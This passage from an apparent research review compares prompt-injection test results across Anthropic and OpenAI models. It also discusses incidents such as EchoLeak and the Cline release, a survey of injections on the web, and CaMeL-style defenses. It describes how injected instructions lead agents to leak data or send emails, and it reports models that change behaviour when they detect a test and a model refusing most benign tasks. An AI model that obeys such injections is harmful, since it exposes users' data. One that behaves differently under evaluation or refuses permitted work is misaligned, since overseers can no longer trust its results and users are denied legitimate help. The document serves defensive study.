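| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four on Gray Swan's test and best in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 did well everywhere except in the browser, where it was almost as easy to attack as Opus 4.8. The Gray Swan results would have misled someone choosing a model for a browser extension, and they are the only ones that can be compared across companies.

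Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, flags text that looks like an injected instruction before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions before the model takes them. With both safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggested in its headline that Anthropic may have solved prompt injection for browsers.

That overstates the result, because even for scenarios like these, zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. More importantly, according to the later card, which has 110 browser scenarios, the red teamers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. So the attackers apparently had no chance to adapt to Opus 5 or look for a way past auto mode. The injection results also don't include how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with auto mode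 on.

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which always inspects incoming text, even when auto mode is off. The browser column without safeguards therefore doesn't describe a product anyone can use. But a company that builds its own browser agent on the bare model gets only the protection it adds itself.

### When a safeguard brings in an older model

Safeguards usually lower the attack success rate, but one of Anthropic's raised it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra filters to stop people from misusing it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a request triggers the cyber filter, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

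In July, Shade's coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts, with at least one success in 8 of the 40 scenarios. In a later test of Fable 5, using what appears to be the same attacker in the same scenarios, 9.70% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. The attacks presumably looked enough like hacking to trigger a filter that passed them to Opus 4.8, which was worse at resisting them.

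The same thing happened to Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 answering 95% of its requests. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. On Gray Swan's test, the switch did no harm because attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered. A product's score can therefore be higher or lower than its model's score.

Settings can affect results as much as filters do. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default had changed. For Opus 5 without thinking, the computer-use figure was 0.39% in the July card and is 3.57% after correction, about nine times as high.

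### A stronger coding attacker

Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade for coding, with longer training and a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic published results for the new version beside those for the old one. In the table, "probes" are the part of the safeguards that inspects incoming text. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded against a model with thinking turned on.

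| Model | Old attacker, no probes | Old attacker, probes | New attacker, no probes | New attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The new attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5. Probes reduced that to fewer than two in ten, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each. The probes would seriously hinder an attacker who gets only one try, but would do little to stop one who can keep trying.

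Some of these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, because the misuse filters were on in this test too. But Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. With the old attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. If the share was similar with the new attacker, then even if every attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded, about 79% of the attacks that Opus 5 itself answered must have succeeded.

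Fable 5.1 may be different, since no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. But the 2,826 requests aren't a random sample. The filter had already sent the other 64% of requests elsewhere, and those may have included the most effective attacks.

Anthropic calls the new test a stress test with a very generous threat model, since the attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. Still, the jump means that Opus 5's low coding rate in July depended heavily on the attacker's limits.

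### What each company discloses

Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about prompt injection. For its own tests, Anthropic reports the number of scenarios and attempts, the success rate per attempt and per scenario, and results with and without safeguards. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives an average for GPT-Red's indirect attacks but doesn't say how many scenarios or attacks the average covers, or compare results with and without safeguards. OpenAI gives more detail about Gray Swan's test, reporting the number of attacks and charting success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

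Both companies rely on Gray Swan for outside testing of injection. This is better than testing only their own models themselves, although AI developers helped to build the benchmark and pay for the contests behind it. VentureBeat's comparison from early 2026 listed Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as Anthropic's outside red teamers. OpenAI had more than 400 external testers, and Google had the UK institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Such lists are little help in judging injection testing, because outside testers also look for other risks and the lists don't show how much time they spent on each.

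Companies also differ in where they report unfavourable results. Anthropic included the new attacker's results, the mislabelled runs and the problem with its own filter in the section on prompt injection. OpenAI reported its most striking failure in the section on alignment. In that test, an agent with a browsing task finds instructions on a simulated message board to do something improper, such as disclose private information. This is close to indirect injection, but OpenAI presents it as a test of unwanted communication between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, although only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks had worked on it. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate.

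Neither company reports in its injection results how many user tasks its models complete under attack. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from models becoming less likely to act on anything they read.

### Better models or familiar attacks

The evidence for a real improvement is strongest for GPT-6 Astra, because it comes from three quite different tests. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, though OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so part of that drop could come from familiarity with them. But in Gray Swan's test, where people wrote the attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the message board test, Astra followed the improper instructions in none of the samples, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol still followed them in 11% of the samples in which it found the board.

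Results for OpenAI's previous family of models show why one kind of test isn't enough. In GPT-Red's tests, the small GPT-5.6 Luna resisted best (2.94% of attempts succeeded, according to TechRepublic), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's attacks reversed the order. Those attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. One possible explanation is that training against GPT-Red had made all three similarly resistant to its kind of attack, while attacks written by people still exposed the differences between them.

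Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 in all four of the July tests, which suggests the progress is real. But in the coding test, Shade had been refined against earlier models, and the attacks in Gray Swan's test came from a contest held months before Opus 5 came out. The results are good evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks that worked on earlier models, but the 90.93% from the stronger attacker suggests that much of this resistance was specific to those attacks.

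Newer models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's general behaviour audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something it chose to do, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 8.83% of Astra's runs in simulated coding work, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company was testing injection at the time, so the effect on injection scores is unknown, but in the experiment by Li, Chew and colleagues, a cue that the run was a test lowered the attack success rate.

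The most useful addition to these reports would be testing by attackers who work directly on the newest model with its safeguards on and have time to adapt their attacks. Anthropic used to report a live bug bounty of this kind in its system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

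## Evidence from deployed products and the open web

Benchmarks, contests and most system-card tests use staged scenarios. Four other kinds of evidence come from outside such scenarios, and each supports a different conclusion. A test of a live product shows that an attack works on something people use. A disclosed vulnerability shows that attackers could have exploited a product until the company fixed it. An injection on a public web page shows that somebody tried to influence a model. Only confirmed harm shows that an attempt succeeded against a real victim, and very little of it has been publicly documented.

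### Thirty-six live applications in 2023

The best-known test of live products is reported in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The team took 36 products from an online directory, including chatbots, writing assistants, coding aids and business-analysis tools, and got 31 of them (86%) to do something their developers hadn't intended. A different team created Open-Prompt-Injection.

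The researchers first tried known attacks on ten of the products. The attacks worked on only two, and only partly. Some products treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, not as a question to answer. Others accepted only certain formats, or worked through several steps and ran out of time. The researchers then wrote a program that revised its attacks based on each product's responses. One product, which lists the pros and cons of a decision, had resisted all the earlier attacks, but the program got it to reveal its developer's instructions in all five attempts.

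The program made five attempts at each of up to five goals per product, such as getting it to reveal its instructions, write unrelated code or compose spam. A product counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. This lenient rule hardly affected the total, because every attempt at every applicable goal succeeded in 27 of the 31 products.

The choice of attacker matters more, because the study covered only direct injection. The victim was therefore usually the company, which might have its instructions exposed or pay for a stranger's computing. Only 13 of the 31 products revealed their instructions, because that goal didn't apply to the others. Getting one of the others, a finance chatbot, to write a sorting program costs its owner a little money but doesn't harm its users.

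Ten companies confirmed the findings, including Notion, which had over 20 million users. Writesonic, the company behind the writing assistant of the same name, confirmed that the assistant's instructions had leaked, and the researchers used them to build a copy that answered much like the original.

The 31 out of 36 result is good evidence that many developers in 2023 released products with little protection against their own users. But the researchers chose products that were easy to access and tested them more than three years ago, so the result is poor evidence of how today's products handle attacks in a stranger's email. Later researchers have often avoided live products. Cui and colleagues, for example, reran published custom GPT instructions on models they chose themselves.

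### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

A company can attack its own products without such worries. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

They advise testing the whole product. Two products built on the same model can be vulnerable to quite different attacks, so an attack that works on the bare model may fail in the product. Testing the model alone also misses weaknesses in the filters, databases and other ordinary software around it. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that could have let a malicious file reach internal systems. The weakness did not involve the language model, so no injection benchmark would have found it. In another operation, the team extracted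 private user data by combining prompt injection with other techniques.

The team starts from the damage an attacker could do and works backwards to how the attacker could do it. The same model needs different tests when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. Simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as ones that require calculations on the model's internals, and sometimes better.

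Bullwinkel and colleagues don't want red teaming to replace benchmarks. A red team can find kinds of harm that nobody has yet written a test for, and those findings can then become new benchmark cases.

Like David C, they expect some injections to get past any defence. Developers should assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information in its input. They can realistically aim to make an attack cost more than it earns, through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

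The paper presents lessons and five case studies but gives no success rates. It doesn't report how many of the 100 products were compromised by prompt injection, or how many weaknesses remained after the repairs. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how secure Microsoft's products are.

### Scores from security vendors

Security companies publish figures that look like results from tests of deployed products but often are not. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across 21 models, from 4.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a 2.4% attack success rate.

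PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and used a program to add attacks based on ones its staff had found. The cases are long and resemble office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. But they are synthetic, and the results describe models, not the products that companies sell.

PromptArmor sells help with managing the risks of AI suppliers, so it benefits when buyers worry about those risks. It also advertises high attack success rates as a strength of its benchmark. That is reasonable for a test meant to expose weaknesses, since attacks that always fail reveal little. But the average success rate of attacks selected because they succeed doesn't measure the risk an ordinary business faces.

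The ranking is also uncertain near the top. The published rates are all consistent with 210 results per model, in which case Carbon and Argon would differ by only four successful attacks. GPT-6 Astra (7.6%) finished ahead of Claude Opus 5 (10.0%), the reverse of their order in Gray Swan's tests, but each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) for the second quarter of 2026 covers 100 AI agent products. Its assessors scored each agent on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and what defences it had. They found that 11% combined a large exposure to attack with strong defences. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claims in its headline that only 11% "survive" a single hostile document, but the article describes no experiment in which anyone gave the agents such a document. An agent that attackers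 can hardly reach would also fall outside the 11%, so the other 89% didn't all fail.

Tech Times calls the assessment independent, but warns that other figures in the coverage come from security vendors. Vendors have an interest in alarming numbers because they sell the remedies. An inventory like AIRQ's can help a buyer notice that an agent has more access than it needs, but it can't show how often an attack on that agent would succeed.

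### EchoLeak

A disclosed vulnerability is narrower but firmer evidence than a benchmark score. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' account of the attack it discovered, says the attack could have exposed anything in the model's input, including the chat history, the files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. Aim thought it very likely that any given customer had been at risk because of Copilot's default settings. The attack also bypassed several protections designed to stop attacks of this kind.

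The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the disclosure, so customers didn't have to install anything.

No one has reported an attacker exploiting the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. The flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Aim Labs repeats Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected, on a page that also promotes Aim's protection against such attacks.

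EchoLeak proves that a widely used product had a serious vulnerability, but not that anyone lost data through it. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether anyone did, since it runs the service and keeps the records, but outsiders can't check its answer. Customers would have had little to report, because the attack needed no action from them. The severity score can't show whether data was lost either, since it rates how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is.

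### The unauthorised release of Cline

On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an outsider could interfere with the official releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline's developers used a language model to sort problem reports from the public, and an attacker could exploit this arrangement by combining prompt injection with more conventional weaknesses.

Eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, a public registry of software for developers. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the intruder used a stolen publishing credential. The version was available for about eight hours, until the company replaced it and cancelled the credential. The only change was that it installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhao and colleagues had tested, on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code in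 the release. The incident didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

How the intruder got the credential is less certain. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had described. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says only that prompt injection "may have enabled" the theft. In a statement the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan says he confirmed the injection on a copy of Cline's repository and did not openly test the original.

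The timing makes Snyk's account plausible. If it is right, an injection led to a real compromise. Users got software they hadn't asked for, but the same access could have delivered much more harmful software. The case also supports Microsoft's advice to test whole products, because the model that read the reports wasn't part of the tool customers installed, and a test of that tool alone would have missed the weakness.

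### Injections on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that somebody had already placed on the web, whereas disclosed flaws come from people who look for them in particular products. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

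The researchers couldn't afford to have a language model read that many pages, so they used a program to search for phrases typical of known injections. They collected these phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then varied the wording to get 3,963 search phrases, which the program looked for all at once. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected servers, including ones no web page links to.

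The searches produced 31,206 matches, but the same phrases can also appear in tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, so the researchers counted a match only if its text worked as an instruction to a model. They grouped matches with similar text and position, labeled a first sample of 1,000 groups by hand, and applied those labels to others that closely resembled them. They then opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed the remaining unclear cases one by one. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each share.

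This left 15,387 confirmed instances, about half of the matches. They checked every match except those in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but browsers don't display. They accepted all of those because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. Just over half of the instances were in headers.

#### How rare they are

Common Crawl had 12,075 injection instances across 1.2 billion addresses, or about one for every 99,000. Some pages had several, so about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. The other 3,312 instances came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched directly for suspicious phrases. Including them would inflate the rate to about one instance for every 78,000 addresses.

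The instances are also highly repetitive. The researchers grouped texts that differed only in details into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. One website's settings can put the same text on hundreds of pages, and all the affected pages in Common Crawl were on 285 hosts.

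Part of this uniformity comes from the search method, because a program that looks for well-known phrases will mostly find injections that use them. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it leaves out images, text in other languages, disguised instructions, most social media, and pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. A skilled attacker has good reason to use several of these, so the sample probably underrepresents the most dangerous attacks.

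#### Attack or self-defence

Site owners placed four-fifths of the Common Crawl instances on their own pages. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting jobs, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. This differs from most benchmarks, in which a stranger plants text in someone else's inbox or website.

The researchers sorted the instances by the text's apparent purpose. An instance could have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than the total number of instances.

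| Apparent purpose | Researchers' label | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Promote a product, source or job applicant | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
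| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

The offensive and defensive categories overlap. The study covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have both disruptive text and text meant to protect their content. Many of these site owners were probably trying to disrupt programs that copy their pages, and an instruction to return random numbers would do that. The label "offensive" therefore fits what the text asks for better than the owners' likely motive.

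Only 13 of the 15,387 instances tried to extract information, the goal that worries companies most. Those 13 could still matter, because the customer-support agents they target may have access to private records. Most of the instances are a nuisance to automated readers but don't put users' bank accounts at risk.

#### Whether any model obeyed

A prompt injection on a web page can fail at several points. An AI agent may never visit the page, or the application may discard the part that contains the injection. The model may also read the injection and ignore it. Even if the model follows it, the result may be a useless summary rather than a harmful action.

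Khodayari and colleagues tested one of these steps using 100 different injections. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, and showed each model every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code behind the page), the server's full response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 runs.

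The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for full responses. Small open models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%, while commercial models such as OpenAI's averaged 0.6% across all four forms. In six runs the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Plain text may be riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers, but the comparison is not entirely fair. About a quarter of the runs with full responses and a fifth of those with HTML ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance comes from failed runs. However, plain text leaves out headers and comments, so some models presumably never saw the injection. The rate among those that did could be higher than 3.9%.

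None of the models had tools, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment. The researchers say that real agents could be either more or less vulnerable.

Google has also searched the public web for known injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search used an archive of two to three billion pages a month and left out social media. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't publish an estimate of how common they were. Without that estimate, the increase could be a handful of pages or many thousands.

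### Confirmed harm

Reports of actual losses are few, and the evidence behind them tends to be weak. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that two campaigns of web injections led to financial losses, and classifies the harm as real and not just possible. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, names no victim and gives no sum. It relies on findings from Zscaler, which sells security products, and the OECD states that such entries don't represent its official views. The entry is therefore weak evidence that anybody lost money, though the campaigns may well have been real.

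Attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, partly by using an AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had spent months getting into employees' computers, in one case through a fake job interview that ended with a malicious coding test. They then used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets.

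That account gives no indication that the attackers planted text for a model to read. Someone who controls an employee's computer may be able to use the company's AI tool just as the employee would. The theft shows that powerful internal tools are dangerous when attackers gain access to them, but on present evidence it shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection.

Cline is therefore the best-documented of these cases in which an injection probably contributed to a real compromise, but even there the link is inferred.

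### The missing denominator

A short list of confirmed cases could mean that products resist most attacks, that few people attack them, or that victims and companies don't notice successful attacks. To calculate a rate that would tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many injections a product read, how many it followed, and how many of those did damage. Nobody outside the companies has these numbers for any major product.

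Suppose an assistant opens a billion pages a month, and injections are as common in them as in the Common Crawl pages of the web study. It would meet about 8,000 affected pages. If it followed 1.6% of the injections, about 130 answers a month would go wrong, most of them harmlessly. But the billion is invented, and the injection rate and the 1.6% may not apply to deployed assistants. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, which people's assistants presumably visit more often. The 1.6% comes from summaries by 13 models, 11 of them open, without the safeguards that companies add to their products. The calculation also leaves out email and private documents, where a single targeted message could do far more damage.

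Companies could fill in only some of this from their own records. They can count the injections that their detectors flag and the incidents that customers report. Neither count would include an injection that gets past the detector and causes a summary to omit a warning without the customer noticing.

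## The case for continued testing and the objections to it

Outsiders don't have companies' records, so they depend on tests to judge how well products resist prompt injection. But a test result describes only one version of a product under one set of attacks. The case for continued testing is that products change, attackers learn, published tests become outdated, and assistants read more outside text while controlling more powerful tools. Even without these changes, no test could try every input.

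Nobody seriously disputes that products change and that some changes make them easier to attack. For example, one of Anthropic's misuse filters passed requests to an older and weaker model. Testers also can't try every input. A stranger using only 1,000 words could write 10³⁰ different ten-word messages. That doesn't prove that a dangerous one exists, but attackers who adapt have usually found one.

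There is also good evidence that tests age. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and called the result MultiAgentDojo. None of its 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even with no defence. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, perhaps because it associates AgentDojo's environment with attacks. (That count is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% of ordinary tasks that the same model reportedly completed without a defence, so some refusals may have come from other runs.)

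The claim that attackers learn is partly a forecast, because experiments have shown that skilled attackers can adapt but not that criminals will make the effort. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use, rather than the blunt commands of earlier years. It gives no counts, though, and most injections found on the public web were copies of a few templates.

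The claim that harm will grow is the least certain part of the argument. David C points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and before most sites had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most applications. His warning is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy. The better-supported claims are enough to justify retesting a product when it changes, but how much to spend on testing depends more on forecasts of future harm.

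### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Since testing can't certify that a product is safe, developers might do more good by spending their testing money on products in which a deceived model can do little damage. David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool that the stranger couldn't use directly.

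*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, by assuming that it might do anything and checking each action from outside the model. The paper analyses eleven attacks on real agents, and in all of them information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. One of the attacks was on Claude Code, which asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out. Its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command, and an injection in a code file could use it to leak passwords and keys.

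CaMeL is the best-known attempt to build such limits into an agent. It extends a design Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how CaMeL works. A user wants to message Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team's chat.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the chat. It writes a short program that fetches the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
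2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the chat, a second model reads it and returns the address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against rules that the developer has written.

An instruction planted in the chat can't add a step, such as forwarding the chat to a stranger, because the planning model never receives it. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong address. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block a message to that address, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

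Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, said that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". In the tests described earlier, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but made agents less useful, and on AgentDyn the agents completed no tasks.

### CaMeL with several agents

Many newer products use a coordinating agent that delegates work to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even if every agent uses it. In their demonstration, the user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, the coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator passed this instruction to the third agent as part of its request, so the third agent's planning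 model treated it as trusted, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to some user request if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes each agent pass instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, though its program can use the data later. The table shows the share of MultiAgentDojo's 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

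| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages in the middle column correspond to nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All nine passed from one agent to another in this way, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. Nine is a small number, so the proof and the mechanism are better reasons to prefer multi-CaMeL than the difference in scores.

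To measure usefulness, the researchers also ran 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the coordinator's program continued without catching the error.

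### What still needs testing

In these experiments, Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. The experiments therefore don't show how well multi-CaMeL stops an attacker who alters a value, such as an address, or how much the rules would reduce its usefulness. Somebody also has to write rules that match what the user wants, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls checking that they match an open research problem. Some requirements don't fit CaMeL's rules naturally, because the interpreter checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of requiring an agent to resolve or escalate an incident before it finishes. Their extension checks the whole program for such requirements before running any of it.

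The interpreter has to work correctly too. Other researchers have found that it can lose track of a value's source when the value depends on an untrusted condition, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language of CaMeL's programs, make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. The proof for multi-CaMeL also covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, not agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals.

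Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to protect, because the planning model can't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with branches for many situations. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add actions but could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

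The objection is right about priorities, since a product that handles money shouldn't depend on a model's judgment alone. But a design like CaMeL needs its own tests for gaps in the interpreter, the rules and the boundaries between agents.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Testing for prompt injection would eventually become unnecessary if better design or training could eliminate it, but David C doubts that this will ever happen. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its special privileges for somebody who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". If a product can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

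Schneier went further in July 2026, writing that prevention is "impossible in the general case", though he added that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, because David C's reasoning applies to current models and doesn't rule out a design that separates the two.

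OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI wants to make attacks harder and more expensive, so that people can eventually trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Until then, the company advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it specific instructions and check what it asks them to confirm.

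Willison (2026) is the most practical of the four, with his advice to avoid products in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

None of the four expects a complete fix soon. They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. David C is willing to tell a company not to build the product, while OpenAI already sells such a product and has a commercial reason to treat the remaining risk as manageable.

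### Will better models make the risk tolerable?

Recent models resist attacks much better than their predecessors did. If this continues, prompt injection might become a minor nuisance like spam, which still exists but which most people with a good filter rarely think about.

Attacks will do less total harm only if their success rates fall faster than exposure grows. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time this year and 0.2% next year. If assistants encounter ten times as many attacks next year, the number of successes will stay the same. If those assistants have also gained access to bank accounts, losses will probably rise.

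Applications also use models weaker than the best available. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a human would, but says that using such a model is "not always feasible or cost-effective". Cheaper models are often weaker. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones and could be tricked into running malware and giving away login details.

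The optimists could still turn out to be right. Less frequent testing would be sensible if several generations of models resisted new, adaptive attacks and companies' records also showed few incidents, but finding that out requires continued testing.

### Would more benchmarks help?

A new benchmark can make security testing worse. Researchers already have dozens of agent-safety benchmarks and several versions of AgentDojo, and each addition makes results harder to compare. Developers can also train on any benchmark that becomes popular.

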